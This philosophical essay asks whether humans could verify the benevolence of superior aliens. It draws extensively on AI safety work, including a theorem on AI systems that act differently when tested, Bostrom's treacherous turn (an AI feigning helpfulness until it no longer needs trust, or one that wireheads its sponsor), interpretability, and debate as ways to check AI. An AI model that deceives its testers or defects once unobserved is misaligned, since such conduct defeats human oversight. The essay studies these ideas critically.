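The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro defends it by arguing that large AI models are flexible enough to follow a great many rules that fit any finite set of observations. He does not intend the theorem as "a universal impossibility result", and he does not claim that testing is useless or that well-behaved systems are deceiving anyone. The theorem shows that a finite test can fail to rule out a flawless impostor. It does not establish what share of impostors are flawless, which could be a fifth or one in a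 billion.

Santos-Grueiro also proves, more encouragingly, that a system can treat tests and real situations differently only so far as it can tell them apart. If *I* is the amount of information its surroundings give it about which one it is in, the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2*I*). Suppose tests and real situations are equally common, and the only clue is right 55 per cent of the time. Then *I* is about 0.005 in natural units (nats), and the probabilities can differ by at most about 10 percentage points. If there are no clues, the system must behave the same way in both.

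The mathematics applies equally to visitors from another planet, because nothing in it is specific to computers. Humans would find the second result hard to use, though, because it is difficult to fool a being much more intelligent than the people testing it. It is also difficult to stage the situation that matters most, in which the being no longer needs anybody's trust. For example, nobody can convince an alien fleet that it has already won control of the Earth.

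The theorem covers only evidence from behaviour, so it does not rule out learning about a system's values by looking inside it. Two systems that act alike may do so through different internal processes, and an observer who could see those processes might be able to tell the systems apart. Santos-Grueiro recommends this approach for AI but does not claim that current tools can guarantee anything. Bostrom expected a sufficiently intelligent system to realise that its makers might be monitoring its thoughts and to adjust them accordingly. Humans would know much less about how an alien's brain worked than about an AI system they had built, and they could study the brain only with the alien's permission.

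### Why people trust one another

An obvious reply is that this argument proves too much, because if good conduct cannot show that aliens are benevolent, it seems that it cannot show that friends are either. Nobody can see directly into a friend's mind, and a friend's kindness over 20 years is also a finite record that an impostor could have produced.

Danaher raises a similar objection against Bostrom. The philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can infer that the sun will rise tomorrow merely because it always has. Danaher suggests that the treacherous turn applies the same scepticism, but only to AI. People rightly ignore Hume's argument in daily life, so perhaps they should ignore this one too. Otherwise they would have to take seriously the possibility that a self-driving car is already superintelligent and biding its time.

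Danaher also compares Bostrom to sceptical theists, who defend belief in God against the argument from suffering. They say that suffering which seems pointless may serve some good that humans cannot understand, so nobody can infer that it is pointless. Bostrom likewise argues that humans cannot infer that a system is kind from the fact that it seems kind, because it may have plans they cannot follow. Danaher thinks the comparison can be taken to show either that the treacherous turn is absurd, and engineers can go on with cautious testing, or that it is a serious possibility, and they should probably stop developing AI altogether.

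The comparison with Hume leaves out the strategic part of Bostrom's argument. An impostor has a clear reason to behave well until it no longer needs trust, while the sun has no motive to rise reliably and then stop. But Danaher is right that a mere possibility should not settle the matter. The calculations with Bayes' rule allow for answers between his two extremes, because they make confidence depend on how probable flawless imposture is. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher guessed that Bostrom would accept something like this and give much less weight to a treacherous turn after a great deal of reassuring evidence, though Danaher could not find that qualification in the chapter.

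The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes a "thick" doubt about whether other people think or feel anything from a "thin" doubt about what they are thinking or feeling. Doubt about the aliens' benevolence is thin, like doubt about whether a salesman is honest, and we can raise it without first proving that others have minds.

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill gave a traditional answer to the thick doubt. He reasoned that other people have feelings because they have bodies like his and behave as he does when he has feelings. Many philosophers now prefer to argue that minds best explain other people's behaviour. This second answer works for creatures very unlike humans, so it could show that the aliens have minds. It is less useful for discovering their motives, because pretence explains sixty good deeds as well as benevolence does.

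In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2000) explains why likeness to oneself helps in inferring the mental states of some beings but not others. That one person has a certain mental state when acting in a certain way is not, by itself, a reason to think that anybody else does. The inference needs background assumptions, which shared ancestry can supply. If two related species inherited a behaviour from a common ancestor, a single evolutionary change can explain why both have the behaviour and the same mental state behind it. Different mental states would have required at least two changes, so a shared mental state is the simpler explanation.

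This reasoning gives no support when the two species evolved the behaviour separately. Some ants capture and exploit other ants, but that is no reason to think they have the motives of human slave owners. The simpler explanation also loses its advantage if different physical states produce the behaviour in the two species. Both problems would presumably arise with aliens, who would share no ancestor with humans and might have nothing much like a human brain. Sober does not conclude that such minds are unknowable, because he thinks scientists can also infer mental states from behaviour without relying on their own case. But humans would lose one of their usual reasons for inferring kind motives from kind behaviour.

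Shared biology does not make every human trustworthy, but people who have dealt with thousands of others know roughly how common kindness is and how long most liars can keep up an act. They have also seen how people behave once they no longer need anyone's good opinion, such as heirs who have already received their money. They can therefore roughly estimate the two numbers that cannot be learned from a clean record alone. If nine people in ten are well-meaning and only one impostor in a hundred never slips, good conduct can raise confidence in a friend to about 99.9 per cent.

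Mutual dependence also encourages good conduct. Few people ever become powerful enough to do without everyone else, so an impostor waiting for that moment may spend a lifetime being helpful. A neighbour who returns borrowed tools only to borrow more is still a good neighbour. Sobel points out that reputation can sustain long-term arrangements even without binding contracts.

Shared biology can be poor protection when the stronger side does not depend on the weaker. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, describes Portuguese captains whose gunpowder artillery and ocean-going ships gave them control of maritime chokepoints. The captains had the same kinds of brains and emotions as the people they overpowered, yet they could extract favourable terms from regions with far more people and wealth than Portugal.

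Humans would need some equivalent of shared ancestry and of dependence before they trusted a superior being as they trust one another. Sober considers ancestry only one example of a common cause that can make two minds alike, so perhaps another cause could have the same effect. Aliens might have evolved in groups that survived by cooperating and caring for their young, which could have given them something like human sympathy. But this would be a stronger reason to expect kindness towards other aliens than towards a weaker species, since humans feel sympathy for one another and still kill chickens for food. For the aliens to depend on humans, humans would have to possess something that the aliens could not take, copy or do without. That might keep the aliens helpful for as long as they needed it, but it would also give aliens who were only pretending to be benevolent a reason to keep pretending.

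### Good intentions and a mistaken idea of the good

Even if humans could rule out deception, the aliens might sincerely care about humans and still be wrong about what is good for them. They might dismantle a culture out of benevolence, and its people might wish the aliens had never come.

Good conduct also cannot rule out that the aliens have a mistaken idea of human good. While their powers are limited, a correct idea and a mistaken one may recommend the same things, such as curing the sick and preventing wars. The two ideas recommend different things once the aliens gain a new power, such as the ability to remove the human capacity for grief. Bostrom describes a treacherous turn of this kind, which need not begin with deceit. An AI system has the goal of making its sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by being helpful and pleasant. Later it discovers that it could achieve the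 goal more fully by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal never changed, so its earlier helpfulness gave the sponsor no warning.

The two risks compound. Suppose humans are 81 per cent confident that a being is benevolent, as in the example with some flawless impostors. If one in four benevolent beings has a mistaken idea of human good that has not yet affected its conduct, the chance that this being is both benevolent and right about human good is about 61 per cent.

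In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer sets aside whether a superintelligent AI would want to follow human instructions and argues that instructing it sensibly would be hard in any case. Ants would have the same trouble with a human who wanted to help them. The human would have to decide, for instance, whether to protect each ant or the colony, which may thrive by sacrificing ants. The ants could not explain which they preferred, or even understand most of the options.

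Asking questions would help humans more with a mistaken friend than with an impostor, because a sincere and candid being would tell them what it thought was good for them and what it would do if it had the power. If they could understand the answer, they could object before it acted. But the being might listen carefully to their objections and conclude that they were mistaken about their own good.

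## The view that goodness beyond human standards cannot be judged

If humans and the aliens disagree about what is good for humans, deciding who is right requires a standard. If the aliens are good in the sense in which people call one another good, humans can judge them by human standards. A plan to remove humanity looks monstrous by those standards, so humans have a reason to reject it. If the aliens' goodness exceeds human standards, the plan may be good in a way that humans cannot grasp. But humans then no longer know what they mean when they call the aliens good, so they have no reason to accept the plan.

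This dilemma differs from McGrath's worry about independent checks, which assumes that people know what moral expertise is but cannot tell who has it. Here they may not even know what it is. Philosophers and theologians have mostly argued about the dilemma in connection with God, who is supposed to be infinite and all-powerful. Aliens would be neither, so some of the arguments apply to them better than others.

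### Comparing the visitor with an ideal

Kant wrote in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that people must compare even "the holy one of the Gospel" with their own ideal of moral perfection before they can recognise him as holy. He pointed out that Jesus asked why people called him good, when only God is good. People also need an idea of God's goodness, which Kant thought came from reason, not experience. He thought good examples could encourage people and show that duty is possible, but could not supply the standard for judging goodness.

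On this view, visitors could not teach humans what goodness is just by displaying it, because humans would already need a standard to recognise it. Kant held that this standard, the moral law, applies to every rational being, and that ordinary people's reason contains it as fully as a philosopher's does. A perfectly good being would follow the same law without feeling it as a command, since nothing would tempt it to do otherwise. It would be better than humans at doing right, but what counts as right would be the same for both.

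If Kant is correct, humans can keep their standards when they judge a superior being. But his argument shows only that they must first compare the being with those standards, and they can do this badly. Williams also doubted how far Kant's ethics had moved beyond humanity. In a footnote to *The Human Prejudice*, he observes that Kant emphasizes rational agents but states one version of his supreme moral principle in terms of how we must treat humanity.

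Rational beings from elsewhere may not share human standards at all. Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*, argue that superior aliens might have evolved so differently that they would not sort living things by intelligence. They also argue that the aliens might not even know that there are moral systems in which life has value, though this ignorance need not make them morally less developed. Unlike Williams's visitors, such aliens could not discuss injustice with humans, because that would require at least some shared moral concepts.

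### Mill's refusal

Henry Mansel, an Oxford philosopher and clergyman, argued in the 1850s that God's goodness is not simply human goodness on a larger scale. He thought the suffering of the innocent and the success of the wicked could not be explained if the best human morality were a complete model of God's. According to an 1866 summary in The Spectator, he reasoned that God is infinite and a finite mind can form only a distorted idea of the infinite, so people have no right to judge the moral law of the Bible by their own consciences.

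Mill had replied in 1865 that people should not use the same word for different things. If he became convinced that the ruler of the world followed principles that the highest human morality did not sanction, he would bear his fate as best he could, but he would not call that ruler good. If it could send him to hell for refusing, he wrote, "to hell I will go." Mill also noticed that believers seldom made the same argument about God's power, and nobody told him that omnipotence might differ so much from human power that God could not kill him. He suspected that people who spoke in God's name needed others to understand God's power without being able to judge his goodness.

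Mansel answered that "good" depends partly on a being's role. A good father and a good son have different duties, but the word does not mean two unrelated things. He imagined a father telling his young son that some of the father's actions might seem wrong now, but that the boy might later learn why they were right. Mansel denied forbidding all reasoning from human goodness to God's. He said he had only called such reasoning fallible, much as someone may recommend precautions in making gunpowder without wanting to ban it.

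Much of Mansel's case does not apply to the aliens. They are finite, so he could not argue that being infinite makes their goodness different in kind from human goodness. Mill's objection applies fully, because it concerns what people mean by a word. Someone who calls the aliens benevolent because they cured a disease is using the word in its ordinary sense. If that person then defends the removal of humanity as benevolence of a higher kind, they have changed the word's meaning, and the cure is no longer evidence that the aliens are benevolent in the new sense.

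The father and son are both finite, so this comparison fits the aliens better. But the son will grow up and can then judge what his father did, and other fathers can judge it in the meantime. Humans would not grow into aliens, and they would discover nothing after being removed. The comparison also depends on the father's role. Mansel thought God could rightly do things humans could not because God had created and governed the world. The aliens did not create humans, and nobody has put them in charge.

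### Reasons that nobody can see

Sceptical theists, to whom Danaher compared Bostrom, avoid Mill's objection by keeping the ordinary meaning of "good" and saying only that God's reasons for allowing suffering may be hidden. The American philosopher Stephen Wykstra wrote in 1984 that, because human understanding is limited, we should expect the goods that justify suffering to often be "beyond our ken".

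Hendricks (2018), in *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge*, explains the idea with a comparison from the philosopher Hud Hudson. Someone who searches a small, open garden and sees no rabbit can conclude that there probably isn't one. They couldn't conclude this if the garden were enormous, parts of it were closed off, and they had poor eyesight. Sceptical theists think that looking for a reason that would justify some suffering is like searching the second garden, because the possible reasons are too numerous, some are too complex for humans, and people may fail to recognise a good reason even when they see it.

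The aliens could likewise have reasons that humans had missed. An all-powerful God who allows suffering for the sake of some benefit must explain why he did not achieve it another way, whereas the aliens might have had no other way. But they could also be mistaken, because they would understand more than humans do without understanding everything.

Sceptical theism defends belief in God's goodness but gives no reason to adopt it. Believers may have other reasons, but humans facing the aliens still need a reason to think the aliens are good. If they excuse whatever looks bad, they also weaken the evidence from whatever looks good. For example, suppose a good being's acts look good to humans 90 per cent of the time and a bad being's acts do so 30 per cent of the time. An act that looks good then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 in favour of goodness, so it triples the odds that the being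 is good. An act that looks bad has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7, so it divides those odds by seven.

Suppose a defender of the aliens says that a good superior being's acts would look good to humans only 60 per cent of the time. An act that looks bad then divides the odds that the aliens are good by only 1.75, but an act that looks good only doubles them. If the figure falls to 30 per cent, both ratios are 1, and nothing the aliens do is evidence either way. A more careful defender might say that humans can judge cures and treaties well but not the fate of a species. This is consistent, but the case for trusting the aliens about removal then depends entirely on cures and treaties.

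### Benevolent lies

The American philosopher Erik Wielenberg argued against sceptical theism on the grounds that God's unseen reasons could include reasons to deceive people. If humans cannot tell what would justify allowing a disaster, they cannot tell what would justify a lie either, so they cannot safely rely on what God tells them.

Hendricks discusses a broader version of this argument by the British philosopher Stephen Law. Someone who sees an orange on a table can normally reasonably believe that it is there. But suppose she thinks that God would deceive her about the orange if he had a good enough reason, and she has no idea whether he has one. Law argues that she can no longer reasonably believe the orange is there, and that sceptical theists are in the same position about nearly everything.

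Hendricks gives the example of the philosopher William Alston, who deliberately gave an essay a misleading title and revealed this near the end. Alston's readers learn that any author might have a reason to do the same, and they cannot say in advance how likely that is. They can still reasonably expect a book's title to describe its contents. Hendricks also argues that a belief can count as knowledge if a properly working mind produces it in suitable conditions, even if the believer cannot rule out a hidden reason for deception.

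These replies are more convincing for oranges and books than for aliens. Readers trust titles because they have opened many books and found the titles usually match the contents. Humans could test many of the aliens' statements in this way, but not the statement that removing humanity would be for the best. Human eyesight may be reliable for identifying oranges, but nobody knows whether humans can reliably judge the motives of a species they have never met.

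The problem arises even if the aliens are not impostors. Doctors have often hidden a fatal diagnosis from a patient out of kindness. People have some idea of when a kind person would lie to them because they understand that person's reasons. If they could not understand a being's reasons, they could not tell when it would lie, so even if they knew it was benevolent, they could not take its word for what it planned to do.

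### The same evidence for a malevolent being

In *The evil-god challenge*, Law (2010) asks believers why a perfectly good creator is a much more reasonable hypothesis than a perfectly evil one. Most people dismiss an evil creator at once because the world contains too much good. Law asks why the evil in the world doesn't likewise rule out a good creator.

Believers usually answer that God allows evil for the sake of something better, such as free will. Law, in *A New Problem of Evil*, reverses each answer to defend an evil god. This god gives people free will because puppets could not be truly wicked, and he tolerates some of the kindness that results. He gives people children to love so that they will suffer more when the children die. If these explanations seem far-fetched, he may have reasons beyond human understanding for allowing rainbows. Law expects readers to find this defence absurd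 and to wonder why the original answers are any better.

If the aliens' defenders can excuse the removal of humanity by appealing to unseen benefits, an opponent can explain every cure by appealing to unseen harms. Hendricks escapes Law's challenge by accepting that the good in the world does not make belief in an evil god unreasonable, since an evil god might have hidden reasons too. This may protect belief in a good God from Law's argument, but would not help people who had to decide whether to trust the aliens.

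Page and Baker-Hytch, in *Meeting the evil god challenge*, argue that a good god and an evil god are not equally plausible. They defend an old theory that badness is only the absence of a goodness that ought to be there, as blindness is the absence of sight. If the theory is correct, nothing could be both wholly evil and the ultimate source of everything else. So if the theory is 60 per cent likely, the probability of an evil god cannot exceed 40 per cent. Collins, in *The evil-god challenge*, argues that the theory has a mirror image, on which goodness is only the absence of evil. Page and Baker-Hytch reply that their best argument for the theory cannot be reversed. They say that "good" ordinarily means meeting the standard for a kind of thing and "bad" means falling short of it.

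This defence does not work for the aliens, because finite beings can be cruel. Indifference to humans would also be enough to make the aliens dangerous. But humans could watch them on many occasions, and perhaps ask other species that had dealt with them, whereas Law's believers have only one world to judge from.

Page and Baker-Hytch also show that calling a being "evil" predicts very little until someone says what the being wants. A god who wanted every creature to be in as much pain as possible at all times would have made a world of constant torture, and a god who wanted only pleasure would have made a world of constant bliss, but the actual world is plainly neither. Humans could learn something by testing the claim that the aliens never kill anyone without consent, because it could turn out to be false, whereas the claim that they are good in a way beyond human understanding is compatible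 with anything they might do.

### Williams on credentials from outside

Kant and Mill thought that a good being must meet a standard humans already have. Williams agreed that humans have no other standard, but he did not think it came from a faculty of reason shared by all rational beings. People can reflect on their sympathies, extend them to animals and change their minds about how to live. He called it "a total illusion" to think that this activity could be justified by a source outside human life.

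Williams's main target was the Ideal Observer, an imaginary figure that some utilitarians use to correct for bias. The observer knows about all the suffering in the world and cares equally about all of it. Williams asked what it would be like to take on that suffering for even a few seconds. He thought it would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would annihilate the planet if they could. He took this to show that people cannot care equally about all suffering and stay sane, and that their limited sympathy is a condition of human life rather than a defect.

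Far-sighted aliens who arrived in a fleet of spacecraft might resemble this observer. Their wish to remove humanity might be sincere and come from caring more widely than any human can. Williams would deny that this gave them authority over humans, since he rejected any cosmic scale on which their concern could outrank human concerns.

For simplicity, Williams considered only suffering. A utilitarian can reply that an observer who also took on all the world's happiness might want to keep the planet. Williams's argument also leaves the aliens free to criticise humans. They might point out cruelty that people had overlooked, and people might be ashamed of it by their own standards.

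### Options that human concepts do not fit

Human standards might also yield no answer. Conitzer uses his comparison with ants to argue that a superintelligent AI would have options that do not fit human concepts well. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans cannot imagine, so he tells stories about humans who serve ants.

In one of his stories, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They lead ants infected with a fungus away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies die. In another, the anthill is sacred, and the humans may do anything that leaves it unchanged. They settle other planets to protect the ants, but they cannot take any ants along, even if the ants might have liked to go. Limits that ants can understand prevent some strange projects, but also much of the good the humans could do.

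Other humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. A council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster, though its members disagree and the ants cannot settle the matter. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since ants that could understand it would no longer be the same kind of creature. If the council gave up and maximised pleasure minus pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants.

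The argument depends on how wide the gap is between humans and a superintelligence. Conitzer allows that if people could understand a superintelligence's plans after a few generations of study, they could still usefully take part in its decisions, but he sees no good reason to be confident of this. Like Danaher, he thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than humans to discover any objective moral facts. But he points out that it might turn out to be right to let humanity die out and fill the universe with lizards.

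Humans understand death and extinction quite well, so the removal of humanity is not much like near-light travel for ants. Conitzer's argument would apply more directly if the aliens offered to change people into something humans have no word for. It could also apply to the aliens' reasons for removal, since humans would understand what they were being asked to give up but might have no concept of the goods it was meant to serve.

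### The chess master's move

People who share a standard often disagree about what meets it, but the dilemma seems to depend on their agreeing. When a chess master gives up her queen, a novice might think she has blundered, only to see her win ten moves later. He was wrong about the move, but he knew all along that she was trying to win, and he didn't need a new idea of winning to see that she had. Similarly, an alien's action might look bad by human standards but turn out to be good by them. Parents who knew nothing about vaccines might be horrified to see a stranger stick a needle into their baby, but might thank the stranger if they understood what it was for.

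A superior being can be good in the ordinary sense and still do things that humans cannot see to be good. Mill could accept this, because the being would still be good in his sense of the word. The chess comparison also improves on Mansel's story of the father and son, since a novice can recognise checkmate without ever becoming a master.

The comparison with chess works when the aliens claim to know a better way of reaching something humans already want, such as an end to war. It works less well when they propose removing humans. The rules of chess determine what counts as winning, so the master and the novice will agree about who has won even if they disagreed about sacrificing the queen. No rules determine how much happiness is worth the loss of a culture, or whether a peaceful galaxy without humans is better than a troubled one with them. Humans would also be the ones sacrificed and,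 unlike a chess piece, would lose things that matter to them.

Humans could therefore ask the aliens what the removal is supposed to achieve. If it would spare other species terrible suffering, humans already have a reason to care, and the dispute is about whether the aliens have the facts right and how to weigh human lives against that suffering. If the aliens name a good that no human has ever valued, they are proposing a different standard of goodness. They might answer that their standard is better, but their success in meeting it would not show humans that it is.

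## The view that humans could know well enough

The sceptical arguments require humans to test the aliens' moral judgment without relying on human moral judgment, or to rule out the possibility that the aliens are impostors who never make a revealing mistake. Nobody meets such a high standard when trusting a doctor or a friend, and several arguments suggest that humans could learn enough about superior beings without meeting it.

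### Judging aliens by what they do

In *Knowing What Matters*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2012) defends the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The philosopher Sharon Street objects that it would then be a striking coincidence if evolution and upbringing had led humans to the truth, since many other moral outlooks are just as consistent. She compares people who trust their moral beliefs to someone who insists she has won the New York Lottery when her only evidence is that she entered.

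Chappell begins by arguing that if we knew nothing about an alien species, we would have no reason to expect it to be right about morality. But we could look at how its members live. If they were generally sympathetic and altruistic, and wanted to promote the wellbeing and harmless goals of other sentient beings, we could be "reasonably confident" that they were on the right track, whatever had made them that way. A history of cooperation and parental care would also count in their favour. If they enjoyed gratuitous torture, we would conclude that they were on the wrong track.

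He applies the same method to humans and admits that this sounds "hopelessly circular". He thinks nobody can avoid the circle and borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a despot demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumptions about the time. Nobody could provide the proof, but this would not show that the clock was wrong. In the lottery, each ticket has the same small chance because a random draw picks the winner. No random draw decided whether pain is bad, so people need not consider "pain is good" equally likely.

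If Chappell is right, humans can have moral knowledge without the independent check that McGrath looked for, and can use it to judge others. But someone raised among white supremacists could reason the same way and conclude that her own group was reliable. Chappell accepts that a mistaken outlook can have the same structure as the correct one, but says that its substance is wrong. So whether humans could know that the aliens are good depends on whether human morality is already roughly right.

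Even if it is, human standards are more useful for showing that the aliens are about as good as humans than for showing that they are better. Suppose humans answer 90 out of 100 yes-or-no moral questions correctly. A perfectly wise being would agree with them on those 90 and disagree on the other 10. But a being that agreed with humans on 90 questions might also share all ten human mistakes and add ten of its own, so that it was right only 80 times. A being that agreed with humans about everything would make all the same mistakes. To find out whether the aliens are wiser, humans need to know who is right when the two sides disagree. Good conduct also doesn't rule out impostors who behave flawlessly, as the calculation with 60 good acts showed.

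### Being shown what one could not have found

The aliens might settle some disagreements by explaining their reasons. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a petition against slavery to their fellow Quakers. They appealed to the Golden Rule and reminded their readers how much travellers at sea feared that a Turkish ship would capture them and sell them as slaves. The Quaker meetings passed the petition upwards, set it aside and forgot it. Later Quakers, such as John Woolman, made a similar case for decades, and in 1776 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting barred its members from owning slaves.

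Few Quakers in 1688 would have written the petition, but many of their successors came to see the force of its argument. They needed only a principle they already believed and enough imagination to put themselves on the captured ship, without having to establish that anyone was a moral expert. Superior beings could perhaps persuade humans in the same way, by pointing out some cruelty that humans had never noticed. Once humans understood the explanation, they could accept the conclusion without relying on the beings' character. They would also have some reason to listen to the beings about harder cases.

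The astronomer Milan Ćirković and the philosopher Ana Katić (2022) argue in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing* that morally superior aliens could give humans a moral education, and that people should therefore support the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. They compare accepting alien values to a free and sincere religious conversion reached through long conversation, though they regret that the comparison recalls so many historical abuses.

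Religious conversion also shows what could go wrong. People have converted freely and sincerely, after much thought, to religions that contradict one another, so some of them must have become convinced of something false. In the early twentieth century, many educated people became convinced that sterilising the "unfit" was a moral and scientific advance. They presumably felt they had seen something their grandparents had missed, as the abolitionists did. A superior being could probably produce that feeling whether or not its argument was sound.

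The two cases differ in ways that people could look for. The Quaker argument was short and rested on a rule its readers already accepted. They had almost a century to discuss it among themselves, much of that time after the original petitioners had died. Eugenics rested on claims about heredity that most of its supporters took from experts. Humans would therefore have more reason to trust an alien's explanation if it was short, started from what they already believed, and still convinced them years after the alien had left. But this test could lead humans to distrust the aliens' best reasons, which might be long and depend on knowledge that no human has.

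Abolition also had obvious beneficiaries. Enslaved people did not need anyone to explain what was wrong with slavery, and they could tell the slaveholders what freedom meant to them. If the aliens explained why humanity should go, humans would make the sacrifice and might never meet anyone who would gain from it.

### Questioning a wizard

In mathematics, people can sometimes verify an answer that they could never have found. According to the Jacobian conjecture, which took its modern form in 1939, a formula that turns one set of numbers into another can be run backwards if it passes a certain algebraic test. In July 2026 an AI model found a formula in three variables that passes the test but cannot be run backwards. The counterexample had been verified by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

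Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the formula, and anyone who can multiply can see why it is irreversible. It turns both (1, 0, 2) and (0, 6, −142) into (2, 6, 0), so nobody given only (2, 6, 0) can tell which one it came from. Confirming that the formula passes the algebraic test takes longer but is routine, and neither check requires trusting the AI model or knowing how it found the formula.

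Nobody has proved that finding is harder than checking in general. The best-known version is the conjecture P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not quick to find. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics, but Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* that none of them brought P ≠ NP any closer to settlement. The following month, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue that researchers had long considered a warm-up for it, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

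People can check some claims by asking questions, even when no known proof is short enough for a person to read. In *The Fable of the Chessmaster*, Aaronson retells a story he learned from Steven Rudich. A man on a street corner tells a crowd that he is God and offers as evidence that nobody can possibly beat him at chess when he plays White. An onlooker objects that the crowd could never try every game, because there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. But the crowd wouldn't need to. With a short series of random questions, each following up on the last answer, it could either expose the man or become as confident as it liked that he had a winning strategy.

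Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A verifier with modest abilities questions a prover that may have unlimited computing power but that the verifier does not trust. Aaronson gives a simpler example in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), in which the prover is the wizard Merlin and the verifier is King Arthur. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are really the same graph with the points in a different order. Merlin claims that two graphs, G and H, are not isomorphic. They have about 10,000 points each, so Arthur cannot try every possible order. Instead, they do the following:

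1. Arthur secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H.
2. He shuffles the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to Merlin.
3. Merlin says which graph Arthur started with.
4. Arthur checks the answer against his coin toss, then starts again with a new toss.

If the graphs are different, Merlin can always give the right answer. If they are the same, the shuffled graph gives no information about which one Arthur chose, so Merlin can only guess. He then has a one in two chance of passing each round and a (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576, chance of passing 20 rounds. Each correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2 in favour of his claim, and 20 correct answers together have a ratio of more than a million.

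A hundred easy moral questions, by contrast, may have a ratio of only 1. Greater intelligence helps an impostor behave well, but it doesn't make Merlin better at cheating, because intelligence can't recover information that isn't there. Arthur can test someone far cleverer than himself because he already knows the answers to his own questions.

This method works for a wide range of problems. IP is the class of problems for which a verifier with limited time can check an untrusted prover's answers by questioning it. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, though it may need an astronomical amount of time. "Limited" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In 1990 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir showed that the two classes are the same, which is written IP = PSPACE. PSPACE includes perfect play at Reversi and Hex on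 boards of any size, and at a version of chess with a limit on the number of moves. Aaronson jokingly calls his field "quantitative theology" and offers IP = PSPACE as an answer to how a god could reveal itself to mortals.

A verifier can sometimes check more by questioning two provers who cannot communicate than by questioning one, as a detective questions two suspects in separate cells. Humans might find it hard to stop two superior beings from communicating. A looser version of the idea, in which two able rivals argue before a weaker judge, has led to experiments with debates between AI systems.

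Arthur's method has weaknesses that would matter with aliens. If Merlin can spy on the coin toss, he can answer every question correctly even when the graphs are the same, and humans could not be sure that a superior being was unable to spy on them. Arthur also learns only that the graphs differ, not why, and he cannot use what Merlin told him to convince anyone else. People who accepted the case for removing humanity on this basis would not know why it was right.

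The biggest problem is that Arthur needs an exact statement to test. He can define precisely what it means for two graphs to be the same, but nobody can define benevolence so precisely. If humans instead tested the statement "this being will never let a human die", a being that put everyone to sleep forever might satisfy it. Mathematicians face a milder form of this problem when they translate a theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Gasarch (2026) explains in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that a mistake in the translation can lead the computer to verify a different theorem from the one intended. To prove anything about an alien's values, humans would also need an accurate description of its mind, which they might have to get from the alien.

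The crowd in the fable would learn that the man was unbeatable at chess, but not that he was God, let alone that he was kind. In *A visit from Alice and Bob*, Yuen tells a similar story in which two strangers prove that they can solve any problem in PSPACE, and their host concludes only that they are really smart. In the aliens' case, interactive proofs could help humans check the mathematics, and might confirm that a particular model of the galaxy predicts war unless humanity disappears. They would not establish that the model was accurate or that peace would justify humanity's disappearance.

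### What an impostor could not afford

Merlin's questions expose a cheat because he cannot answer them. Another way to expose an impostor is to ask for something it could do but would not want to do. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a degree can be evidence of ability even if students learn nothing useful, provided that less able people find it too hard to be worth getting. Economists call this a costly signal, and it works only if it is harder to send for the people it is meant to exclude.

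The aliens' signal must require a sacrifice greater than what an impostor would gain from being trusted, but no greater than a benevolent being would willingly make. Suppose a benevolent being would make some sacrifice 90 per cent of the time and an impostor only 10 per cent. The sacrifice then has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of benevolence. If both would make it 90 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1, however large the sacrifice looks to humans.

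Most gifts that would impress humans fail this test. A cure for cancer might take a superior being only an afternoon's work. Even a real sacrifice might serve an impostor if it gained more in return, as when giving up a fleet of spacecraft helped it gain a planet. Humans would have to know roughly what the aliens valued before they could tell what was a sacrifice for them.

Giving up power is a more promising signal. In December 1783, George Washington resigned as commander of the American army and went home to his farm. If he had planned to make himself king, he would have been giving up the army he needed to do it. Similarly, the aliens might give humans a veto over everything they did on Earth. An impostor whose plans humans would never accept would then lose everything it had come for, while a benevolent being would lose only the chance to help people who mistakenly refused.

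Humans would have difficulty knowing whether the aliens had really given up their power. Americans could see that Washington had no army at his farm, but humans could not be sure that the aliens had no weapons hidden behind the Moon. The aliens would also keep their intelligence, which might be enough to win the power back or persuade humans not to use their veto.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes how an agent might make its promises credible. It could change its own final goals so that it wanted to honour its commitments for their own sake, and let others verify the change. It might do this for selfish reasons if nobody would make deals with it otherwise, but its commitment would then be sincere. To verify the change, humans would need to understand how the being's mind worked. They would then know that it kept its promises, which is useful but doesn't show that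 it cares about humans.

If the aliens were clearly much stronger than humans, their restraint would also be evidence of benevolence. Suppose they could have taken the Earth on the day they arrived, but instead spent the next hundred years curing diseases and asking permission. An impostor that wanted the planet would have had no obvious reason to wait. This is better evidence than good conduct from a being that still needs human trust. The evidence would be weaker if an impostor might have had a hidden reason to wait, such as studying humans undisturbed or fearing a third civilisation that punished conquest.

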